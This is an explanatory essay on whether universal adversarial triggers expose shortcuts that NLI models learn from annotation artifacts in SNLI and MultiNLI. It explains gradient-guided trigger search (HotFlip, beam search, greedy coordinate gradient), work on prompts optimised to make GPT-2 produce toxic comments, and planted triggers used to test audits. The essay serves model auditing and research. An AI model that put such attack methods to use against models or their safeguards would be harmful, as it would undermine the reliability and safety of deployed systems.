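# Can universal triggers reveal the shortcuts that fine-tuned models learn from flaws in their training data?

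## Shortcuts, annotation artifacts and universal triggers

A universal trigger is a short, fixed piece of text that pushes a model towards a particular output, whatever input it is added to. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, named these strings and gave a method for finding them. They intended the strings for attack, since anyone who knows one can make the model fail, and for diagnosis, since a string that works on nearly every input must depend on something general in the model. In their experiments on one language task, most of the strings were words that the people who wrote the training examples had overused.

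That finding suggests a way to audit models. Developers cannot simply read a model's decision rules off its weights, but they can run a trigger search on the finished model and check whether the resulting strings point to rules that nobody intended. Safety researchers would also like to detect spurious goals, meaning stable aims or criteria that a model acquired because they happened to coincide with reward or correct labels in training. Whether the 2019 result extends to such goals depends on a few distinctions that are easy to miss.

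### The task and the people who wrote the data

The task is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" must be true if the premise is, so the correct label is entailment. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" may or may not be true, so it is neutral. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" conflicts with the premise, so it is a contradiction.

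Those sentences come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how it was built. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw captions of photographs without the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 labelled pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same procedure for MultiNLI (often MNLI), with 387 annotators and 433,000 pairs. Its premises came from ten genres, including government documents, fiction and telephone conversations.

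Workers were given a label and had to write a sentence to fit it. Gururangan and colleagues think that they used quick strategies: removing a number or a gender to get an entailment, adding a purpose to get a neutral sentence, and negating something to get a contradiction. The loading dock example shows all three. Gururangan and colleagues also suspect that an example in the SNLI guidelines primed workers to write about animals and the outdoors whenever they needed an entailment. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the guidelines offered "There are animals outdoors" as a true alternative and puppies running to catch a stick as a possible one.

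Quality control would not have caught these artifacts. Bowman and colleagues had four more annotators relabel about a tenth of the pairs, and kept a label if at least three of the five people agreed on it. But the bamboo-stick contradiction is labeled correctly, so this check would not flag it. Gururangan and colleagues stress that the fault lies in the distribution of examples, and that no single example has to be wrong.

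### What fine-tuning does with such data

Most current language systems learn in stages. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set out the version that became standard for tasks like NLI. In pre-training, the model learns to predict words that have been hidden in a large body of unlabelled text (for BERT, 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia). Fine-tuning then continues training this base model on labelled examples of the task. The premise and the hypothesis go in as one sequence with a separator between them, and a new output layer turns the model's internal summary of the pair into a score for each label.

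For three labels and the smaller BERT, that new layer has only 2,304 weights, compared with roughly 110 million inherited ones. Fine-tuning adjusts both the new and the inherited weights to make the correct label more probable. It tends to strengthen any pattern that helps predict the label, whether that pattern reflects meaning or the habits of paid caption writers.

In their 2019 trigger experiments on NLI, Wallace and colleagues attacked models of an older design, which were built specifically for NLI on top of pre-trained word representations and trained on SNLI. Strictly, their result concerns models that learned the task from flawed data, and extending it to fine-tuned models requires separate evidence. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) points to a more recent gap, since nearly all the work on how NLI models react to altered inputs predates instruction-tuned language models,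 which researchers normally evaluate without task-specific training.

### Artifacts in the data, shortcuts in the model

An annotation artifact is a regularity in a dataset that predicts the label only because of how people wrote or labelled the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) express the statistical part of this as the inequality P(label | attribute) ≠ P(label), where the attribute might be the presence of a word. Legitimate clues also satisfy this inequality, so a further criterion is needed to decide which correlations are spurious.

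Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label, because meaning comes from how words combine. In NLI, each word should therefore occur equally often with all three labels. They also model how human bias breaks this balance in a task with two labels. Suppose that whenever a person comes across a given word with the "wrong" label, they discard the example with probability r and draw another. The share of the word's occurrences with the favoured label is then 1/(2 − r), which is one half when r is zero, two thirds when r is one half, and close to one when r is close to one. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples in the same way does not reduce the artifact.

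Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that a model is sometimes right to use such a word. If the premise describes a sum that grows over time, "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, but a reader can't tell that without seeing the "not". They call a word necessary if changing it would change the label, and sufficient if adding it to another example would produce the label. Negation words in NLI are often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a good model has to use them and goes wrong only when it uses them alone.

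A shortcut is a rule that a model relies on and that works on its training distribution, but isn't the rule it was meant to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. A rule based on shape and a rule based on position both score well on these pictures and on new ones with the same layout. Only testing on pictures with a different layout can distinguish the two rules, and it showed that the network had learned position.

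So an artifact is a property of the data, and a shortcut is something a model learns when it exploits an artifact, which a given model may or may not do. Ravuru and Srivastava accordingly define the attributes that a model exploits as a subset of those that correlate with a label. A shortcut also doesn't have to involve particular words. For example, a model can predict entailment because the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise, whatever those words are.

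### One trigger at work

Wallace and colleagues put the word "nobody" in front of every entailed hypothesis in the test set and left the premises unchanged. The hypothesis in the loading dock example becomes "nobody There are at least three people on a loading dock". One of their models had labelled most of the pairs correctly before the change, but afterwards it labelled more than 99% of them as contradictions.

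Their count treats the original label as still correct. That seems fair for full sentences, where the prefix makes the text ungrammatical without giving it a clear new meaning. It is less fair for the caption fragments that SNLI also contains, since "nobody playing outdoors" is a meaningful denial. Still, a competent reader would be unlikely to answer "contradiction" almost every time. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, the word is close to sufficient for the model's answer but far from sufficient for the correct label.

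### Three claims about a trigger

Concluding from this demonstration that SNLI taught the model a bad rule about "nobody" involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The sensitivity claim is that the string changes the model's output. One can test it by attaching the string to a set of inputs and counting how many of the model's predictions change. A trigger search automatically finds strings that pass this test. Another way to test sensitivity is to edit a suspected word out of real examples and see whether the prediction changes. None of this requires access to the training data.

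The association claim is that the string tends to appear with a particular label in the fine-tuning data. Testing this requires only the data, not a model. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, report that in the SNLI training set, 2,368 examples containing "nobody" are labeled contradiction and 13 have another label. These counts establish the association for this word.

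The origin claim is that the model became sensitive because of that association. This is the claim an auditor usually cares about, and the other two together do not prove it. "Nobody" is a negative word in ordinary English, so a model may have linked negation with disagreement before it saw any NLI examples. Serrano and colleagues point out more generally that when a model and its fine-tuning data share a bias, the model may still have learned it in pre-training.

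Evidence that a shortcut comes from the training data has to involve the training process, and the most direct way to get it is to change the data and retrain. Serrano and colleagues weight the training examples so that words are no longer associated with particular labels, then fine-tune new models on the weighted data. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, use the same approach to study a different behaviour. They notice that many worked solutions in a model's training data open with the word "okay", so they replace it with "chicken" throughout, retrain, and check whether "chicken" now has the effect that "okay" had.

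Retraining takes a lot of compute, but other methods need less. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, estimate how a prediction would change if a given training example counted for more or less, without retraining the model. These estimates are guaranteed to be accurate only for a class of simple models that excludes BERT, so they check them by removing examples and retraining. Another method is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, for instance, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and study the difference. Such a comparison can show that a sensitivity arose during fine-tuning, but identifying the examples that caused it takes more work.

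### What an auditor needs

Suppose an engineer receives a finished model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* to ask what a method for explaining models would have to do for her. They work with images and do not test trigger searches, but their standards also apply well to such searches.

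Above all, the method has to find a shortcut that nobody named in advance. If the engineer already suspects the tag, she can paste it onto some images and see how the model responds, but that test doesn't help when she has no suspicion. Trigger searches look promising because they start from the whole vocabulary and need no hypothesis. However, they return only a string, and someone still has to work out which rule, if any, it stands for.

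An auditor also needs few false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues measure false alarms by applying a method to models known not to rely on the suspect signal. A string found by a trigger search may change the model's output without reflecting any rule that the model uses on ordinary inputs, or it may reflect a rule that has nothing to do with flaws in the data. An auditor who reports every such string as a learned shortcut will lead developers to repair datasets that were not at fault.

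The last requirement is to know what the method missed. A search that returns five words may have missed a sixth shortcut, and an empty result could mean a clean model or a weak search. Estimating the miss rate requires models whose shortcuts are known beforehand, so Adebayo and colleagues deliberately train models on contaminated data. They add a signal to the images of one class, train the model, and then add the same signal to images that the model would otherwise place in other classes. If more than 85% of those images switch to the contaminated class, they count the model as relying on the signal. They count a model as normal if it stays below 10% for every signal and class. The equivalent for text is a planted trigger, a string that someone has deliberately trained into a model. Researchers know many of the artifacts in SNLI and MultiNLI, but nobody has a complete list against which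 to check a search.

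## What the training data shows: word statistics and hypothesis-only tests

Much of what researchers know about the artifacts in SNLI and MultiNLI goes back to 2018, when two teams independently showed that a classifier can often predict a pair's label from the hypothesis alone. If the label depended only on how the two sentences relate, no classifier could do much better than chance from the hypothesis alone. These tests are relevant only to the association claim. They also led to the word rankings that Wallace and colleagues later compared with their triggers.

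### Predicting the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues built a hypothesis-only baseline by training fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it labelled 53.9% of test items correctly when they came from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% when they came from other genres, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

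"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concludes that artifacts are enough to classify two thirds of SNLI. This somewhat overstates their effect, because random guessing among three labels already gets a third right. If the hypothesis-only classifier guesses at random whenever it lacks a usable cue, it has a cue for about half of SNLI and a little under a third of MultiNLI.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). They trained InferSent, a neural network that normally encodes both sentences, on hypotheses only. For two of the datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. For five others, people judged pairs that researchers had put together by other means. Programs produced the last three by converting data from other language tasks.

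| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Hypothesis only (% correct) | Most common label (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written to a label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI (development set) | written to a label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SciTail | judged | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | judged | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | judged | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | judged | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| SPR | converted | 86.6 | 65.4 |
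| FN+ | converted | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | converted | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On the other four, it gave every item that label. The relative gains are largest where people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label, which is consistent with crowd workers using quick strategies. But the classifier also gained 21 points on SPR, where it outperformed the best published system, which had access to the premise.

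Some of this signal reflects knowledge that a good model should have. Hypotheses in SPR ascribe properties to things, and the classifier correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected the claim that a campaign was. In FN+, however, bad grammar is a genuine artifact. A program replaced words with supposed paraphrases to create the dataset, which often produced broken English. When Poliak and colleagues read a sample, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier had correctly called entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly called not entailed. A ranking of words would not find this artifact, because no particular word marks bad grammar.

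### Which words give the label away

In SNLI, single words carry much of the signal. Gururangan and colleagues ranked them by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a class c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

A word scores zero if it occurs with a class exactly as often as chance predicts. With three equally common classes, a word that occurs in only one class gets the maximum score, log 3 (1.10 in natural logarithms).

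Three invented examples illustrate the formula's weakness with rare words. Word A occurs 400 times, 380 of them in contradictions. Word B occurs 4 times, always in contradictions. Word C occurs 40,000 times, 15,200 of them (38%) in contradictions.

| Invented word | PMI | PMI, adding 1 | PMI, adding 100 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (380 of 400) | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.72 | 26.2 |
| B (4 of 4) | 1.10 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.8 |
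| C (15,200 of 40,000) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 19.8 |

Plain PMI ranks B above A, although B's four occurrences are weak evidence. A word that is unrelated to the labels and occurs four times has a 1 in 81 chance of appearing only in contradictions, and a large vocabulary contains many such words. Gururangan and colleagues therefore smooth the counts by adding 100 to each word's count for each label before they compute the score. A then has a smoothed count of 480 out of 700 in contradictions and still scores 0.72. B's score drops to 0.03 because its smoothed count is 104 out of 304, about a third.

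Which words count as artifacts depends partly on the smoothing constant. An analyst who lists every word scoring above 0.5 will report only A after adding 100, but both A and B after adding 1. Because the constant is fixed, scores also depend on the size of the dataset. If the same crowd workers had written a tenth as much, A would occur 40 times, 38 of them in contradictions, and its score with 100 added would be 0.20. The choice of constant can therefore change how well a trigger search appears to do when it is graded against such a list.

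With 100 added to each count, the top-ranked SNLI words make sense. The words most associated with entailment are general ones such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which follow from the dogs, guitars and beaches in the captions. Those for neutral hypotheses add details that the caption doesn't settle, such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite". Those for contradiction include "nobody" and "no", but also "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

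Even the five highest-ranked contradiction words in SNLI are fairly rare, and none occurs in more than 3.2% of contradictions. The leak therefore consists of many cues, and a trigger search that returned all five words would find only a small part of it.

Gardner and colleagues replace the arbitrary constant with a significance test. If a word has n occurrences and a share p̂ of them carry one label, then

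z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the share expected without bias, one third for SNLI. Corrected for testing 28,000 words at once, the threshold lies at about z = 5. A passes easily and B fails, as with smoothing, but C now passes too. PMI all but ignores C because the imbalance is slight, yet 40,000 occurrences leave no doubt that it is real. SNLI has many words of this kind, among them "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" and "near" for entailment.

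To test whether such slight imbalances affect models, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, after fine-tuning on SNLI, and left the other half of the input empty. The model's average probability for the associated label was higher for words with a high z than for words with a low z, by 14.7% for entailment, 12.5% for contradiction and 7.9% for neutral. One-word inputs are unlike anything in SNLI, so the effect may well be smaller in full sentences. If it does carry over, it is a problem for audits by trigger search. Gardner and colleagues stress that these words influence the model even when their PMI is too low to make a universal trigger, so a search for strings that flip nearly every prediction would miss them.

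Some cues consist of several words. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, counted patterns of up to three words, some with gaps between them. They kept only patterns that occur in at least 50 training examples, because a pattern that occurs once is always perfectly associated with some label. In SNLI, 99.7% of hypotheses containing "tall human" are neutral, and 94.2% of those containing "in [any word] bed" are contradictions. A classifier that used only such patterns reached 64.4% accuracy on SNLI, versus 60.2% for one that used single words.

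Sentence length is also a cue. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral, and that a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments. A model could learn to label short hypotheses as entailments, and a list of suspicious words would not reveal that shortcut.

### Hypotheses written by language models

Developers now often use language models to write data that they would once have paid crowd workers to write. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral follow the original SNLI instructions to write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises. They then fine-tuned BERT to predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was 96% on hypotheses by GPT-4, 91% on those by Llama-2 and 86%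 on those by Mistral, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

The labels were mostly correct. In a sample of 300 pairs, the two researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. But GPT-4's writing was more repetitive than the crowd workers', and more than 10,000 of its contradictions contain the phrase "swimming in a pool". The two sets of hypotheses also give away their labels in similar ways, since a hypothesis-only classifier trained on human-written SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses. Many of the words that give away a label come straight from the prompt, including "couch", which appears in the SNLI guidelines' example of a contradiction.

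Careful instructions can reduce the problem. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SEA-NLI*, a test of knowledge about Southeast Asian cultures, by having GPT-5.2 write the pairs under rules aimed at known artifacts. The model was not allowed to form contradictions by simply adding "not" or to use hedges such as "might" in neutral hypotheses, and it had to keep the three hypotheses for a premise within four words of each other in length. A pilot found that some frequent words still went with particular labels, so the researchers banned those words too.

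They then discarded any pair that either a word-based classifier or DeBERTa, a strong NLI model, labelled correctly, and had GPT-5.2 write a replacement. Only 492 of 23,712 pairs (2.07%) passed in the first round. The pass rate was low partly because the filter was strict. DeBERTa was given both sentences and may have labelled many pairs correctly by sound inference.

The final check is weaker evidence than its scores suggest. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 77 to 88 with both sentences and 21 to 29 with the hypothesis alone. Chomphooyod and colleagues note that the hypothesis-only scores are below the 33 of random guessing. However, on three equally common labels, a model that always answered "neutral" when it had no premise would score only about 17. Unlike the 2018 tests, the check also doesn't measure how much a classifier could learn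 from the hypotheses, because neither model had been trained on SEA-NLI hypotheses. Some cues clearly remain, since ranking the three labels by how many words the two sentences share still gives an F1 of 54 on the main part of the dataset, down from 57 before filtering.

Filtering can also create artifacts, as Gururangan and colleagues had warned. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in entailed and neutral hypotheses and now points to those labels. (Others keep such examples and give them less weight in training.)

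### Whether models use the leak

The model being audited may rely little on a cue that a hypothesis-only baseline uses, because it receives both sentences and can learn to use the premise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies language models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong, similarly notes that a successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists, but not that models use it.

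Gururangan and colleagues tried to close this gap by splitting the test sets. They called an item easy if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard otherwise. The best of the three NLI models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

The gap is suggestive, but it could have other causes. Easy items may be easy for good reasons, since "animal" does follow from "dog". And fastText scores zero on the hard items by construction, so a model that gets 72.7% of them right must be doing something other than what fastText does most of the time. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with hard items in which every telltale pattern points to a wrong label. These misleading cues hurt RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pre-training, less than the weaker InferSent. RoBERTa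 fell from 98.9% on easy items to 75.8% on hard ones, and InferSent from 97.2% to 58.9%.

Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, replaced every premise with "Something is happening." and tested whether a fine-tuned RoBERTa still produced the original label. It did so for 51.4% of the easy hypotheses and 28.1% of the hard ones; chance would give 33.3%. So RoBERTa had learned the cues and used them when the premise was uninformative. The test doesn't show whether it also uses them when the premise is informative. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) object to tests that delete the premise, because a model may behave oddly on any input unlike its training data. A stock sentence is less unusual than an empty premise, but the objection still partly applies.

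A fairer test gives the model a real premise but changes its content. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) chose items whose labels a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-based model had predicted correctly, then rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. One hypothesis reads "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." It contradicts the original premise, in which the girl walks an ox through a green field, but follows from the edited one, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same label for both premises.

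A RoBERTa model trained on full pairs classified about 73% of 300 such edits of SNLI items correctly, compared with 91% of the ordinary test set. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that the model has learned to use the premise despite the artifacts. They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because these baselines show only that a model might ignore the premise.

Their title claims a little more than their results support. RoBERTa's accuracy was 90% when the edit turned a contradiction into an entailment, but only 42% on the 50 items where it turned a neutral pair into an entailment. The edited premises in the second group may have been harder to judge, or wording typical of neutral pairs may have kept the model at its old answer, and the figures don't show which.

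Elazar and colleagues automated the idea and applied it to ten datasets and many models. They swapped the premise for one from a random other pair, so the correct answer was almost always neutral, and counted how often the model changed an earlier answer of entailment or contradiction. They found that reliance on one part of the input depends mainly on the dataset, and that measuring the leak in the data and measuring the model can lead to different conclusions. When they gave GPT-3 more examples in its prompt, its test accuracy rose, but its answers depended less on the swapped part.

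Recent language models may also have memorised benchmark items during pre-training. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* compares this explanation with shortcut learning in eight such models. When the researchers deleted all nouns, systems that answer directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. Memorisation does not seem to explain this, because prior exposure made no consistent difference. Items whose premises occur in the public training data of the OLMo models lost about as much accuracy as the rest.

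To rule out memorisation more firmly, the researchers tested the models on new items that none of them could have seen. Two other language models wrote 168 items in the style of MultiNLI and 148 under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "no", all seven models tested this way kept more of their accuracy on the cue-free items. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, but length alone is unlikely to explain this reversal. Another limitation is that most items had a single annotator.

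The models also answered 93–98% of the intact cue-free items correctly. They can evidently draw the inference without the cue, and they rely on the cue when the words needed for the inference are missing. The researchers did not fine-tune these models on NLI, yet the models respond to the same cues as a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on it. This complicates an audit of fine-tuning, because even a sensitivity that matches the fine-tuning data may predate fine-tuning.

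### What a weak baseline leaves open

A dataset can contain a shortcut even when a hypothesis-only baseline fails on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset to show this. They copied each SNLI example three times, once for each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. Every hypothesis then occurs equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance, but a model that receives both parts can simply read the label from the premise.

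A premise-only classifier would detect that trick, so a second version puts one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and only the combination determines the label. For instance, A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction and A with D means neutral, while B, D and F each also occur with the other labels in other combinations. A classifier that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis therefore can't predict the label from the code word.

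Real data contain milder versions of this. BERT reached 70.1% accuracy on SNLI from the hypothesis alone. When Feng and colleagues added one word, the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. One of these items was the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the added word "camera". The correct label is contradiction, and in similar training examples children who face a camera are smiling.

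Feng and colleagues regard the extra word as useless to a human reader and the pattern as an artifact. That seems too strict for some of their examples. A person might guess from the word "train" alone that a boy "is playing with toys", so part of the 15% may be sensible guesswork. The camera example is more convincing, because a camera doesn't rule out a crying child.

Such pairings matter for trigger searches because a universal trigger has to work on almost any input. If a model has learned that "crying" signals contradiction only when the premise mentions a camera, adding "crying" to arbitrary hypotheses will change few predictions. The search could therefore find nothing even though the model has a shortcut, just as a hypothesis-only baseline can fail on a dataset where such pairings reveal every label.

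## How a universal trigger is found

Wallace and colleagues treat the search for a trigger as an optimisation problem, looking for the string of a given length that makes the model most likely to give a chosen answer, averaged over many inputs. They can't try every string, because a vocabulary of 28,000 words gives about 22 trillion three-word strings. Instead, they use the model's gradients to guess which words are worth trying, so the search requires access to the model's weights.

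### The objective

Before the search starts, the researcher chooses how long the trigger will be, where to attach it and which label it should produce. For NLI, Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the hypothesis. The researcher also picks a set of inputs whose correct label is something else, for instance entailed pairs if the target is contradiction. The search then looks for

t* = argmin_t E_{x∼D} [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

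Here t is a trigger, x is an input from the dataset D, and (t; x) is that input with the trigger attached. Given (t; x), the model f outputs a probability for each label. The target label is ỹ, and L is the loss, which for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability of ỹ. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. E is the average over D, and argmin_t picks the trigger with the lowest average loss.

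A trigger can achieve a low average loss without changing many answers, because it can make the target label much more probable on an input without making it the most probable one. Researchers therefore also report an attack success rate, the share of inputs from other classes whose predicted label the trigger changes to the target label. Wallace and colleagues search for triggers on a dataset's development set and measure their effect on its test set.

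This rate counts only predictions of the target label, which matters because a trigger can lower accuracy without producing that label. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeats the search on SNLI but reports only how far accuracy falls. The search found the word "mars" both when the goal was to turn entailments into contradictions and when it was to turn neutral pairs into entailments. Accuracy dropped to under 2% both times, but one word is unlikely to push a model towards both labels, so at least one of the searches probably failed to produce its target label.

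### One replacement step

The search begins with a placeholder, usually the word "the". Inside the model, each word is a list of numbers known as its embedding. The researcher attaches the placeholder to a batch of inputs, runs the model, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the placeholder's embedding. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each number in the embedding increased slightly. After averaging the gradients over the batch, the researcher scores every word in the vocabulary:

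score(e′) = (e′ − e) · ∇L

where e is the embedding of the current word, e′ is the embedding of the candidate and ∇L is the average gradient. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the candidate replaced the current word.

This invented example uses embeddings of two numbers to show the arithmetic; real ones contain hundreds. Suppose the target label is contradiction, the current word's embedding is (0, 0), the average gradient is (0.8, −0.5) and the current loss is 2.0.

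| Candidate | Embedding | Score | Estimated new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | (−1, 1) | −1.3 | 0.70 |
| cats | (−0.6, 0.2) | −0.58 | 1.42 |
| outdoors | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.3 | 2.30 |

For "nobody", the calculation is (−1 × 0.8) + (1 × −0.5) = −1.3. The search picks the word with the lowest score because the loss falls as the target label, contradiction, becomes more probable. A word with a negative score is predicted to make contradiction more probable, and a word with a positive score, such as "outdoors", is predicted to make it less probable.

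The estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to find single letters whose replacement would fool a news classifier. For example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about Soweto changed the classifier's label from world news to science and technology. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, testing every possible replacement would take about 14,000 runs of the model, while estimating all their effects takes one forward and one backward pass. HotFlip attacks one text at a time, and Wallace and colleagues made the method universal by averaging the gradient over a batch of texts.

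### Why the estimate needs checking

The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from one word to another, which cannot be true in general. If the current loss in the example were 1.0, the estimated loss for "nobody" would be −0.3, but this kind of loss cannot be negative.

The score also favours distant words. In the example, the predicted fall in loss per unit of distance is 0.92 for both "nobody" and "cats". "Nobody" scores better only because it is more than twice as far from the current word (1.41 versus 0.63). Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) note in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* that such predictions get less accurate with distance.

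The search therefore uses the scores only to make a shortlist. It puts each word on the shortlist into the trigger, runs the model on the batch and keeps the word with the lowest actual loss. If that loss were 1.1 for "nobody" and 0.9 for "cats", "cats" would become the new trigger. The researcher then computes a new gradient at "cats", scores the vocabulary again, and repeats the process until the trigger stops changing. On SNLI, the shortlist had 40 words. Wallace and colleagues found in a test on a sentiment classifier that checking several candidates this way gave much better triggers.

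Checking the shortlist catches words that the estimate overrated, but it can't recover good words that the estimate left out. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how often the estimate goes wrong in the related task of finding short texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B. When they drew replacements from the 1,024 best-scoring tokens (words or parts of words), the ones that helped were spread almost evenly over the ranking, although the largest gains were concentrated near the top. When they drew replacements from the model's own predictions instead, many of the helpful ones had poor scores. The tokens that the estimate undervalued most were largely punctuation and formatting.

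These results concern internal features, so the error may be larger or smaller for a classifier's output. An auditor who wants a one-word trigger can avoid this error by computing the actual loss for every word in the vocabulary, which takes more computing but is feasible for a small classifier. Longer triggers require a shortlist.

Jones and colleagues improve the shortlist by averaging gradients computed at several randomly chosen words, instead of relying on the gradient at the current word. They tested this by searching for prompts that would make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce particular toxic comments. On three-token comments that at least one method got the model to produce, their search succeeded 58% of the time. *AutoPrompt* (2020), which adapts the search by Wallace and colleagues and uses a single gradient, succeeded 29% of the time.

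### Searching for several words

When the trigger has several words, the best choice for one position depends on the others. Wallace and colleagues update the positions from left to right using beam search, which keeps several of the best triggers at each step. With a beam size of 5 and 20 candidates per position, the search tries 20 words in each of five partly updated triggers, computes the actual loss for all 100 results and carries the best five to the next position. Beam search helped a great deal in attacks on question-answering models but hardly at all in attacks on classifiers, for which they mostly kept only the best trigger at each position.

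Zou and colleagues introduced the greedy coordinate gradient optimiser in 2023. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an extension of AutoPrompt, which decides in advance which position to change. At each step, greedy coordinate gradient shortlists replacements for every position, tests a random sample from all the shortlists and makes the one replacement that lowers the loss most. According to Maloyan and colleagues, this small change makes the search considerably more effective with the same amount of computation.

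### What the objective leaves out

All these searches optimise the effect on the model's output. The objective used by Wallace and colleagues has no term for readability or for how often a word occurred with the target label in the training data. Whether an auditor can make sense of the resulting trigger depends largely on choices the researcher makes around the objective.

The simplest of these is length. Wallace and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier that labelled about 86% of positive film reviews correctly. A one-word trigger cut its accuracy on those reviews to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%. But an auditor can look up a single word in the training data and count the labels of the examples that contain it. With a ten-word trigger, it is unclear which word or combination of words is responsible.

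The strange words in a long trigger may contribute to its effect. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) tested a similar idea on garbled prompts that a search had optimised to work like a given natural prompt. Replacing one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word generally changed the model's output more for the garbled prompts than for the natural ones, so the odd tokens affected the output. These prompts were not universal triggers, but the same test would be easy to run on a trigger.

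### Words that legitimately signal the label

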